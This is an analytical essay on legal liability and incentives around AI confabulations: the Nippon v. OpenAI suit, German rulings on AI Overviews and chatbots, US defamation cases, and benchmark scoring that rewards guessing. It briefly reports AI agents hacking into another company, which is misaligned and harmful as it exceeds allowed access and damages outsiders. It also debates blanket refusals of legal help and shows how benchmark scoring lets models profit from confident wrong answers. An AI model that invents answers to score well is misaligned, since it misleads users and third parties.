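The complaint identifies only one invented precedent in all these papers. Dela Torre cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 federal court decision in South Carolina. When Nippon's lawyers looked up the reference, they found a case about overtime pay, and the exact page led to one about a refused promotion. They then asked ChatGPT about *Carr v. Gateway*, and it gave the same reference and a summary. A real case of that name exists, a 2011 Illinois Supreme Court decision about an arbitration clause, so ChatGPT may have garbled it.

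Some of the alleged facts were false too. One filing claimed that Japanese regulators had punished Nippon for deceptive marketing and for failing to pay benefits on a million policies. Nippon, an American company, replies that those regulators have no authority over it and that the filing misrepresented actions that may have involved its Japanese parent. The complaint doesn't establish whether this mistake came from ChatGPT or Dela Torre.

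Most of the alleged burden didn't depend on anything the model made up. Dela Torre demanded surveillance records within five days in a case that had been closed for a year. She tried to bring in a senior executive for questioning, and she asked the court to make Nippon's injured lawyer prove his injuries. Her motion to reopen the case cited a real rule of procedure, and she filed it two days before the one-year deadline for the grounds she gave. A model that never invented a precedent could have written nearly all of this, so the case is mostly about bad advice and the ease of producing legal documents. A tool that checked citations would have saved Nippon very little of the $300,000.

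### The three claims and OpenAI's defence

Nippon's first two claims are interference with a contract and abuse of process, and it didn't sue for negligence. Both claims are intentional torts, which can cover purely financial loss but require Nippon to show knowledge or intent. Third parties generally face this problem, because the theories that don't require intent mostly exclude lost time and money, and the theories that cover those losses require a state of mind that is hard to attribute to a company whose chatbot made a mistake.

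To win its interference claim, Nippon must prove that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. Nippon argues that OpenAI knew because she had described the settlement to ChatGPT. But it also says that on 3 January 2025, four days before she allegedly began using ChatGPT for legal help, she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case. OpenAI could therefore argue that ChatGPT didn't give her the idea. Nippon alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT still "encouraged and reinforced" the idea and drafted the motion that made the breach possible.

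Nippon cites *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 case about software that played the game World of Warcraft automatically, to show that a programmer can be liable for interference. But the appeals court didn't find the programmer liable and sent the question back for trial. The software also existed mainly to do something the game's rules forbade, while ChatGPT has many legitimate uses.

The second claim is that OpenAI aided and abetted an abuse of the legal process. The complaint describes at length Dela Torre's anger at Nippon, which it presents as her improper motive. It offers much less to show that OpenAI knew of that motive and chose to help.

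Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* describes the third claim, that OpenAI practised law without a licence, as the most novel. Kalish observes that Illinois has a 1917 statute against corporations practising law, which looks like the obvious choice, but Nippon relied on an older act written for unlicensed individuals. In 1841 the state's supreme court described that kind of restriction as protecting a litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". On that view, the law exists to protect people like Dela Torre, and it isn't obvious that her opponent should collect damages under it.

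In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a person, doesn't practise law, and "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent". It said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that whether her arguments were appropriate was for the judge in her own cases to decide. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* also quotes OpenAI's statement that Nippon's "apparent frustration with having to defend a pro se lawsuit" doesn't make the company liable.

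Nippon replied that OpenAI's intent is what matters, because it is suing the company and not ChatGPT. According to Kalish, Nippon argued that OpenAI showed intent through the way it trained the model, and that it knew of the conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon also cited research finding that AI agents persist, adapt and plan in ways the law usually treats as signs of intent. OpenAI answered that persistence isn't enough and that intent depends on whether the AI desired the result. Nippon then pointed out that OpenAI had described its own agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal in its report on an incident in which they hacked into another company.

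A law book can be very useful and still intend nothing, so OpenAI is less inconsistent than Kalish thinks when it praises ChatGPT's legal help but calls it a mere predictor of words. Nippon's better argument is that a company can be responsible for a tool even if the tool intends nothing, but that is a product liability argument, and Nippon didn't bring a product liability claim.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that OpenAI's system was defective because it had no built-in refusal to draw legal conclusions about a user's own case, although a safer design was available. A court could then examine one design decision instead of millions of separate conversations. This test is more manageable, but the type of loss still matters. Illinois has followed the economic loss rule since 1982, when its supreme court refused to let the buyer of a cracked grain tank recover purely financial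 losses in tort. The same rule would probably prevent Nippon from recovering its $300,000 in tort.

The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no ruling seems to have followed. A victory for Nippon on its present claims would help few other third parties. A librarian, for example, has no settlement for ChatGPT to undermine and no lawsuit to defend. English law offers no clear guidance on a case like this either, because the UK taskforce's statement leaves out the economic torts, such as inducing someone to break a contract (Burges Salmon, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*).

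### Reasons to limit developers' liability

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid that advances access to justice in courts". That is a serious argument for people who can't afford a lawyer. If developers had to pay the other side's costs whenever a user filed a bad motion, they might stop answering legal questions, and people with good claims would lose help too. Dela Torre is not the best example, because she had a lawyer who gave her the right advice. But the order Nippon wants would affect everyone in Illinois who uses ChatGPT for legal help.

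The hard-coded refusals that *Designed to Cross* recommends have a similar drawback. If ChatGPT had refused to discuss Dela Torre's case, it would not have encouraged her, but it also couldn't have told her that her lawyer was correct. An accurate answer might have saved Nippon more money than a refusal, since Dela Torre already distrusted her lawyer and wanted to go ahead.

*Economic Harm* quotes William Bishop, a law professor who made a more general argument in 1980. He thought courts should limit liability for information when it is valuable to many people, when the producer can't charge all of them for it, and when full liability would discourage its production. Chatbot answers clearly meet the first condition. They partly meet the second, because many people use chatbots for free and a library doesn't pay OpenAI for the questions that ChatGPT answers correctly. Whether they meet the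 third depends on how much developers would have to pay. Nobody knows what all the wasted searches cost, so neither developers nor libraries can show whether developers could afford to pay for them.

Deciding claims for $20 searches one at a time would also cost more than the claims are worth. American class actions can combine many small claims into one, but they work best when the same evidence settles the main issues for everyone, and here each request would need its own evidence of where the title came from and how long the search took. These claims would also add to the courts' workload when AI has already increased the number of filings. A fund paid for by developers would avoid most of this work, but it would take legislation, because a judge can't create one in a negligence case.

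## False statements about a named person or company

A third party has a much better chance in court if the false statement is about them. Defamation law protects reputation directly, so a claimant can sue without the injury or damaged property that the rule on pure economic loss would otherwise require. The claimant has to show that somebody communicated a false and damaging statement about them to at least one other person, so one answer to one user can be enough. In many places, they also have to show that the speaker was at fault. Unfair-competition law can also help a business that loses customers because of a false claim, though usually only against a competitor.

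### The Munich ruling

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests for that name. An AI Overview above the ordinary results answered yes and described the business as known for dubious practices. It stated that the publisher and a subsidiary lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed names to avoid identification. It also advised readers on what to do. The overview had mixed up the publishers with unrelated companies.

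The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so they complained again through its online form. Eight days after the first letter, a search still produced a similar text. On 28 May Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the interim injunction the publishers had requested.

Google mainly argued that it only runs a search engine. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had held that a search engine operator doesn't have to act on other people's web pages until someone points out an obvious violation. The Munich judges therefore had to decide whether the overview was Google's own statement, and they found that it was. The AI had answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and only Google could influence the algorithms. Above all, the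 overview made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about a different company and didn't mention the publishers.

The reasons for protecting search engines didn't apply either. People need search engines to find their way around the internet, and an operator can't investigate every page it links to. But people can manage without AI Overviews, because they still have the links. Google can also compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

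Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German press law already treats headlines this way, because some people read only the front page. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its links.

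Their last argument applies to almost anyone an AI system makes false claims about. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, because those owners had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that took some work to disprove. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* calls this the most consequential passage of the judgment.

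The ruling leaves unclear whether Google is liable from the moment a false overview appears. Because the publishers had complained, the court left open whether the duty to check might begin only with a complaint. If it does, the injured company still has to discover the statement and complain before Google has to check it.

### What the publishers got

Google may not repeat the banned statements, and the order isn't limited to Germany. It could be fined up to €250,000 per violation, payable to the state. By the time of the judgment, the original texts had disappeared, and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court issued the injunction anyway, because the algorithms might produce the claims again and Google hadn't signed a binding promise to prevent that.

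The court ordered Google to pay 80 per cent of the court fees and 80 per cent of each publisher's legal costs. Each publisher must pay 10 per cent of the court fees and of Google's legal costs, plus the remaining 20 per cent of its own. German courts normally calculate recoverable fees from a statutory scale, so a company whose lawyers charge more than the scale pays the difference. The publishers had asked only for an injunction, so the order does not compensate them for lost sales or for the time their staff spent on the problem.

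The decision is provisional. Google disagreed with it, said it planned to appeal, and described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. Google had a month to appeal, but it is unclear whether it did, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. There seems to be no appeal ruling so far.

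### Other German courts

The Munich ruling is one of several recent German rulings on false or disputed AI answers. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees the rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich as converging on holding the operator responsible, although they rest on different laws. LG Berlin II (2026) took a different view of AI Overviews four days after the Munich ruling.

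| Court | Law | What the claimant had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, September 2025 | Competition law | A dominant company obstructed its business, here through a false overview | Claim failed |
| Hamburg, September 2025 | Personality rights | The chatbot's operator was responsible for a false statement that harmed its standing | Interim injunction |
| Hamm, May 2026 | Unfair-competition law | A business misled consumers in a way that could affect their decisions | Injunction and €260 |
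| Munich, May 2026 | Corporate personality rights | Google was responsible for false statements that harmed its standing | Interim injunction on most points |
| Berlin, June 2026 | Trade mark and unfair-competition law | Google used the trade marks in its own commercial communication, or competed unfairly with it | Claim failed |

In the Frankfurt case, plastic surgeons considered an overview of a medical procedure to be false. According to PPC Land, the court accepted that an incorrect overview could be unlawful obstruction but found that this one wasn't false when read in full. The rule applies only to companies with a strong market position, so it would be little use against a small developer.

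The campaign group Campact obtained an injunction in Hamburg against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Grok had posted on the social network X that Campact received taxpayers' money, which was false.

The Hamm case was about a clinic's own chatbot. In April 2025 it falsely told a visitor that the two doctors who run the beauty clinic Aesthetify were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and offered to book an appointment. When asked again, it gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sent the clinic a warning letter and then sued. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its training material contained no such claim.

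The higher regional court in Hamm treated the chatbot as a tool that the clinic controlled. After the warning letter, the clinic had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction to the model and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The judges concluded that the clinic could have done this before launching the chatbot, since patients were bound to ask about qualifications. They did not decide whether a leading question from the user would change the result, and they allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

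Patients were the main people at risk, but surgeons who had earned the title could also have lost business to the clinic. Under German law, competitors can also sue over such claims, and an association that sends a justified warning letter is entitled to recover its costs. The €260 was a flat payment for those costs, and it is a rare example of someone getting paid for pointing out an AI system's mistake.

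The Berlin case shows how limited unfair-competition law is when the chatbot's owner doesn't compete with the claimant. A perfume company objected to Google's overviews, which listed cheaper imitations of its brands. The court held that the company couldn't bring an unfair-competition claim because a perfume seller and a search engine don't compete. Google also wasn't paid for naming the imitations and had no part in selling them. A pizzeria would probably face the same objection if it sued Google in Germany over an invented discount.

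The two courts also disagree about how AI Overviews work. The Munich court held Google responsible partly because it controls the algorithms. The Berlin court thought Google had no decisive influence on the content, which depended on what third parties had published, and that users would recognise the overview as a new format for search results. But the perfume overviews in the Berlin case largely repeated the linked pages, whereas the Munich overview contained invented claims. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) concludes that the rulings don't necessarily conflict. This seems right, especially as the Berlin court was deciding whether Google had used a trade mark, not whether it had defamed anyone. Google will probably still cite the Berlin ruling in Munich.

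### Fault in American law

German law doesn't require fault for an injunction of this kind, so the Munich court didn't have to decide whether Google had been careless. American defamation law generally requires a private person to prove at least negligence. Public officials and public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant published the statement knowing it was false or seriously doubting its truth.

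In US defamation law, a public figure must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it. This test suits newspapers better than chatbots. A reporter may have doubts about a story, but usually nobody at the developer has seen the chatbot's answer before the user does. A public figure will therefore struggle to win a lawsuit over a chatbot's first false answer. If the chatbot repeats the statement after a specific complaint, it is easier to argue that the company knew it was false.

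*Walters v. OpenAI* is the best-known American decision. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Riehl had good reason to doubt this, found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

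The judge gave several reasons, each enough to defeat the claim. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he already knew. Walters hadn't shown negligence, let alone actual malice. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them, and holding it negligent just because its model still made mistakes would be liability without fault. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

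The result is reasonable on these facts, because the only reader didn't believe the accusation. Riehl, a user, did lose the hour and a half he spent checking it.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case. It sued Google in March 2025 over AI-generated search answers that wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result and puts its damages at between $110 million and $210 million. If it can show that customers read the false statement, believed it and left, it will have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. It will still have to prove fault and the size of the loss, and a few cancelled contracts would fall far short of a total that large. No court seems to have decided the merits yet.

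In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google. He alleges that Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but applied ordinary precedents at this early stage, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

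Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. He is probably a public figure, so he needs to show something like this to prove actual malice. His source is the chatbot, which is poor evidence because a chatbot can invent facts about its own programming as easily as about anything else. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true, and Adams thought it too early to reject the theory.

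Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because its search engine, Bing, had confused him with a man convicted in a terrorism case. In 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms of service. A person can therefore lose access to the courts over a false answer given to someone else, because they used the company's products for another purpose.

### Whether a disclaimer helps

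The Georgia judge gave considerable weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, but the German courts have given similar arguments less weight. In Hamm, the clinic argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the answer. The judges replied that many people trust a computer more than a person, and that the clinic would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it expected customers to distrust it.

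The Munich court found nothing in the overview to suggest that it might be unreliable. TCI Law reports that AI Overviews now end with a small grey notice that they may include mistakes, but it is unclear whether the notice was there in January. A prominent warning at the top might lead to a different ruling, though TCI Law doubts that the current notice is enough.

A warning is fair to users, who can decide whether to rely on the answer. It does much less for the person or company the answer is about, who never agreed to the risk. General warnings also seem to have little effect on what people do, as in the experiment with medical students. If courts accept them as a defence, developers could avoid liability with a sentence that prevents hardly any harm. A better test would be whether the person who read the statement had reason to doubt it, as Riehl did.

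### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may give American developers another defence. It protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network. A company loses this protection for content it helped to create or develop, even in part.

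Google has a reasonable argument that Section 230 protects it when an AI answer closely follows a web page. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the law protected Google from a lawsuit by a man whose name had appeared in a search snippet next to words about indecency with a child. The words came from an entry about a different case on the same page, and Google's software had only shortened the text. A company could argue that an AI summary is just a longer snippet.

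The argument for Section 230 protection is much weaker when the statement appears in no source, because then nobody else provided it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said they don't think it covers generative AI. Supreme Court justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested in a 2023 hearing that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, but the court didn't decide the point. OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230 in *Walters*, and no federal appeals court appears to have settled the question.

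Many cases will fall in between, like the Wednesday deal at Stefanina's. The pizzeria supplied the offer, and Google's summary apparently made it false by leaving out the day. A court would have to decide whether Google shortened the pizzeria's statement or created a new one.

### Stopping a statement and paying for the loss

An injunction stops a statement, while damages pay for the harm it has already done. Suppose a false overview costs a shop $50 a day and stays up for 100 days. An injunction on day 100 prevents further losses but doesn't recover the $5,000 the shop has already lost. Damages could replace the $5,000, but if the overview stays up, the shop has to sue again to recover later losses.

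German courts can grant an injunction quickly and without proof that the claimant lost customers. The Munich publishers got theirs about four months after the first search. To win damages, they would have to show at least negligence and a loss caused by the overview. Their February letters would help show negligence, because Google kept displaying similar claims after receiving them.

In the United States, by contrast, courts have traditionally refused to ban a statement before a final judgment because the Constitution protects free speech, though many will now forbid someone from repeating a statement that a court has found defamatory. An American business may therefore have to spend years proving fault and loss before a court orders the developer to do anything. If it wins, it may recover its lost profits but will normally pay its own lawyers.

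An injunction is also harder for a chatbot's operator to obey than for a newspaper, which can delete an article, because a model can make the same accusation in different words. The clinic in Hamm could filter out one job title, but a developer that blocks a person's name also blocks answers about everyone else who shares it. In 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood, the Australian mayor it had falsely linked to bribery. TCI Law considers stopping the AI from making negative statements about anyone, but points out that the AI would then be useless to someone asking whether an email is a scam.

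EU data protection law also gives a named person the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected or erased. The Munich publishers couldn't use this right because it doesn't cover companies.

### Whether a harmless invention could qualify

Most AI confabulations that burden small businesses aren't insulting. ChatGPT told people that Soundslice could import tablature, which made the product sound better than it was. The company's reputation would suffer only when people tried to use the feature and found it missing. A defamation claim would probably fail, because the statement itself has to make people think less of the company.

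The Munich judgment deals with a similar claim, made in one overview, that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency. The court didn't think this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers lost on that point because they hadn't proved it was false. Soundslice could easily have proved that it had no tablature importer, but it would still have had to persuade a German court that saying it had one harmed its standing as a business.

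The Hamburg ruling suggests that this is possible even without an insult. A campaign group that relies on donations has good reason to object to a false claim that it receives public money, even though receiving such money isn't disgraceful. Section 824 of the German Civil Code might also help, because it covers false factual claims likely to harm someone's credit or livelihood, whether or not they are insulting. It could apply to an invented discount that leaves a restaurant with angry customers, although no court seems to have applied it to an AI answer of this kind.

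The closest American claim is injurious falsehood, which covers false statements that damage a business's financial interests, even if they don't harm its reputation. According to the *Restatement*, the business can recover sales it lost directly because of the statement and the reasonable expense of countering it. That comes closer than anything in negligence law to compensating a third party for correcting a confabulation. But the business has to prove a specific financial loss and show that the defendant knew the statement was false or acted with reckless disregard for the truth.

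Stefanina's could try to meet that test by telling Google about the false offers and then recording every customer who left because of them. It would then have to sue one of the world's largest companies for a small amount of lost profit.

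## What reasons developers have to prevent these costs

A small pizzeria is unlikely to sue a developer over a model's confabulations, and most libraries have no grounds to sue. Developers therefore need another reason to stop their models from inventing things. Test scores can provide one, because developers use them to guide training and advertise new models.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that saying "I don't know" is never the best response under this kind of marking, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scale may still put "I don't know" below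 a passable answer that contains invented facts.

Suppose two models each answer the same 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. A scoreboard that counts only correct answers ranks the second model higher, by 64 to 60, even though that model has made 36 false statements that somebody might act on. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues wrote that such scoreboards motivate developers "to build models that guess rather than hold back". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) made the same case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

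They propose deducting points for errors and telling the model in advance how many. With a deduction of 3 points per error, the 10 per cent guess is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points. The cautious model still scores 60, while the one that guesses falls to 64 − 108 = −44. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*, a test has to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points per error. That is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points for 75 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent.

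Kalai and colleagues want the existing tests of reasoning and programming to penalize wrong answers. One extra test for hallucinations would do little good if developers could still gain more from models that guess on all the others.

### One threshold for the user, another for everyone

Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty for errors might reflect the harm they do in the real world, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. The total harm also depends on whether we count harm to people outside the conversation.

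Suppose a right answer is worth *b* to the user. A wrong one costs the user *c* and costs third parties *e* on average, and abstention is worth nothing to anybody. An answer with probability *p* of being right benefits the user when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

If we count everyone's losses, the answer is worthwhile only when

*p* > (*c* + *e*)/(*b* + *c* + *e*).

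With *b* = 1, *c* = 1 and *e* = 2, the thresholds are 50 and 75 per cent. An answer whose chance of being right is between these thresholds benefits the user at other people's expense. If the chance is 60 per cent, the user gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average and third parties lose 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A developer that cares only about its users will want the model to answer, even though this leaves people worse off by 0.6 overall. In this example, a test penalty of 1 point per error would match the user's interest, and a penalty of 3 points would match everyone's combined interest.

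For most questions the gap between the thresholds is probably much smaller, because *e* is an average over all wrong answers and many of them never leave the chat. If *e* is two cents, as in the example of a tax on invented titles, and *b* and *c* are ten cents each, the thresholds are 50 and about 55 per cent. The gap is much wider when a user asks for a precedent to cite in a court filing or for a company's phone number, because they will probably act on the answer straight away. A developer could therefore spare third parties much of the cost by making its model more cautious about a few kinds of answer.

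Third parties can also benefit from right answers. For example, a library benefits when a chatbot answers a question that someone would otherwise have emailed to the library. If each right answer in the first example also benefited a third party by 1, the threshold for everyone would fall from 75 to 60 per cent.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, describes a test that does penalize errors. Artificial Analysis is an independent firm that compares AI models. The questions cover subjects such as law, health and software, and each has a short, exact answer that usually only an expert would know. The model can't search the web, and it is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or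 not attempted.

Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. The results below for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the firm's current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The others are from October and November 2026 and come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Figures marked with an asterisk are approximations calculated from the published ones.

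| Model | Guessed when it couldn't answer correctly | Correct, of all questions | Incorrect, of all questions | Score with 1 point off per error | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | Below 79% | Over 12%* | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57%* | 79% | 12%* | 67 | 43* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65%* | 17%* | 48 | 13* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 4–5%* | 54 | 44–46* |
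| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48%* | 2%* | 46 | 42* |

Artificial Analysis deducts 1 point per error, and Claude Fable 5.2 has a clear lead on that scoring. With a 3-point deduction, Gemini 4 Carbon would draw level with it, and Claude Opus 5.5 would fall far behind. Models might guess less if the instructions stated the larger penalty, so the last column is only a rough guide.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all make very capable models, but the models' guessing rates range from 4 to 59 per cent, so how readily a model guesses is at least partly up to its developer. Abstaining doesn't require the most advanced technology, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a guessing rate of only 8 per cent. The reasoning setting also matters, as Carbon's rate was 11 per cent at high effort but only 4 per cent at medium effort.

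OpenAI has shown that a developer can reduce guessing without giving up correct answers. Its models' guessing rate on one test fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On an updated version of the test, the rate was 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra but rose to 59 per cent for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The test doesn't show why developers made these choices, and Google may not have had librarians in mind. It also doesn't show how often a model misleads people in ordinary use, when it can often search the web and nobody has told it to abstain if unsure. Nor does it measure how many of the questions Argon abstained on it would have answered correctly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model which abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of the 36 models they first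 tested.

Adding knowledge to a model can protect third parties, as can a low guessing rate. Fable guesses more readily than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers because it has more knowledge. In 2025 GPT-5 at high effort got 39 per cent of the questions right and guessed on 81 per cent of the rest, so it answered about half of all the questions incorrectly. Developers have strong commercial reasons to add knowledge, and third parties benefit even if nobody considers them. But no model's knowledge will cover every archive, so someone who asks about an obscure letter still depends on the model abstaining when it lacks the answer.

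### What leaderboards and customers reward

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 per cent of the index and not guessing makes up another 5 per cent. Suppose a model knows 60 per cent of the answers and has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing whenever it doesn't know raises its accuracy to 64 per cent, which adds 0.4 points to the index, but also raises its guessing rate from zero to 100 per cent, which subtracts 5 points.

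The index therefore gives developers some reason to prefer abstention. If OpenAI cut GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate from 59 to 11 per cent without losing accuracy, the model would gain 2.4 points, about half its 5-point improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits fewer hallucinations for part of the gain that brought Google level with OpenAI on an earlier version of the index. But another test in the current index, HLE-Diamond, counts only correct answers and makes up 10 per cent of the total, so guessing can still raise a model's score there.

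A low confabulation rate can also earn good press. The headline of Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate". Bad press can motivate developers too, but it usually requires a good story. A chatbot whose confabulation leads a music website to add a feature gets coverage, while a librarian's fruitless search doesn't. Concern for reputation therefore leads developers to focus on embarrassing mistakes, which aren't necessarily the ones that burden third parties most.

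Customers may not want a more cautious chatbot. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the mathematician Wei Xing argues that penalties for errors would reduce hallucinations but make chatbots less pleasant to use. Xing thinks users want confident answers to any question, and that working out how certain an answer is takes more computing power than guessing. He concludes that the business incentives in consumer AI work against reducing hallucinations.

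Xing wrote before the Gemini 4 models came out. They suggest that at least one large developer now sees a market for caution, but they don't yet prove him wrong. When Artificial Analysis tested Argon and Carbon, Google had released them only to selected users, so the general public had not yet had a chance to become annoyed with them.

Business customers are more likely to pay for accuracy. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, helped develop a version of its legal test in which work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Artificial Analysis also runs this test. An invented precedent hurts both sides in a case, so a law firm that insists on real precedents also spares its opponents from searching for ones that don't exist. The interests of readers and librarians overlap much less, because a reader who gets an invented recommendation loses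 a few minutes and may be happy with the next book on the list.

### Contracts and insurance

Developers' contracts mostly make users responsible for wrong answers. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, require users to check an answer's accuracy before using or sharing it. This is sensible, but few people read the terms, and OpenAI has nothing to gain from taking action against a reader who asks a library for an invented novel. The librarian isn't a party to the contract, so normally can't enforce it.

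OpenAI's terms have also required business users to cover its costs if a third party sues over their use of the service. Suppose a tour company used ChatGPT to write about hot springs that don't exist, and the local pub sued OpenAI. Even if the pub won, OpenAI could try to recover the money from the tour company. That might make tour companies more careful, but it would give OpenAI less reason to improve the model.

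Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies have offered to defend paying business customers against certain lawsuits over what their models produce, so a developer can end up paying for a third party's loss. However, these promises mainly concern copyright and other intellectual property. They might help compensate a novelist whose work a model copied, but not a novelist whose readers keep asking for a book the model invented. Customers asked for this protection because copyright lawsuits can be ruinous. They don't worry that librarians will bill them for time spent searching for invented sources.

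Insurance premiums reflect the claims an insurer expects to pay. If hardly any third parties can claim for wasted time, even a careful insurer has no reason to ask how many invented titles a model produces. Third parties can claim for defamation, however, and rulings such as the one in Munich may make insurers more interested in false statements about companies.

Some insurers would rather not cover the risk. In January 2026 the US insurance data company Verisk introduced standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Businesses can also buy specialist policies, including one for AI errors that the start-up Armilla began selling through Lloyd's of London in 2025. A business without cover has more reason to be careful, but only about errors that someone could sue it over.

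### Checking items before the user sees them

None of these pressures helps a librarian or a pizzeria much, so any large change would probably have to come from new rules or from developers' own decisions. For books, articles and court decisions, the most promising step is to have software look up each item before the chatbot displays it. The developer can build this check once for all its users, and it removes invented titles before anyone can ask a library for them.

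The check should use ordinary program code to look up every title, which would avoid two problems with relying on the model's own judgement. Kalai and colleagues point out that access to search doesn't remove the reward for guessing, because a model can still guess when the search finds nothing. According to Jackson and colleagues, models that misjudge their own knowledge also search when they don't need to and fail to search when they should.

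The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a chatbot recommends 1,000 titles, of which 20 are invented, and the check catches 18 of those. If it also flags 7 per cent of the real ones, as the tool in Aaron Tay's test did, it will flag about 69 real works. Hiding everything it flags would remove almost four real titles for each invented one. Showing the flagged titles with a note that the software found no record would be better. Users could then still find an obscure book, and a librarian who saw the note would know to be suspicious.

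Lookups also cost money. If an invented title costs libraries two cents on average and one title in fifty is invented, checking a title saves libraries at most 0.04 cents. That might pay for a query to the developer's own copy of a catalogue, but probably not for a new web search. The benefit to users, who also waste time on invented titles, would justify spending more.

Automatic checks are less useful for discounts and product features because no catalogue lists them. The software could check the company's website, but the model may find the right page and still leave out the condition that matters, as with the Wednesday deal at Stefanina's.

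### Correcting a false answer after a complaint

A legal duty to correct false answers after a complaint would suit businesses better. At present a firm can ask the developer for a correction but usually can't force one. Such a duty would give the developer a reason to correct false answers, and it would block few useful ones because it would apply only to statements that somebody had challenged.

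A duty to correct false claims works only if the chatbot keeps repeating the same claim. ChatGPT told many people that Soundslice could import tablature, so one correction could have stopped the unwanted uploads once Soundslice's founder, Adrian Holovaty, had worked out their cause. The duty would be nearly useless for libraries, because a chatbot can invent a different article for each user.

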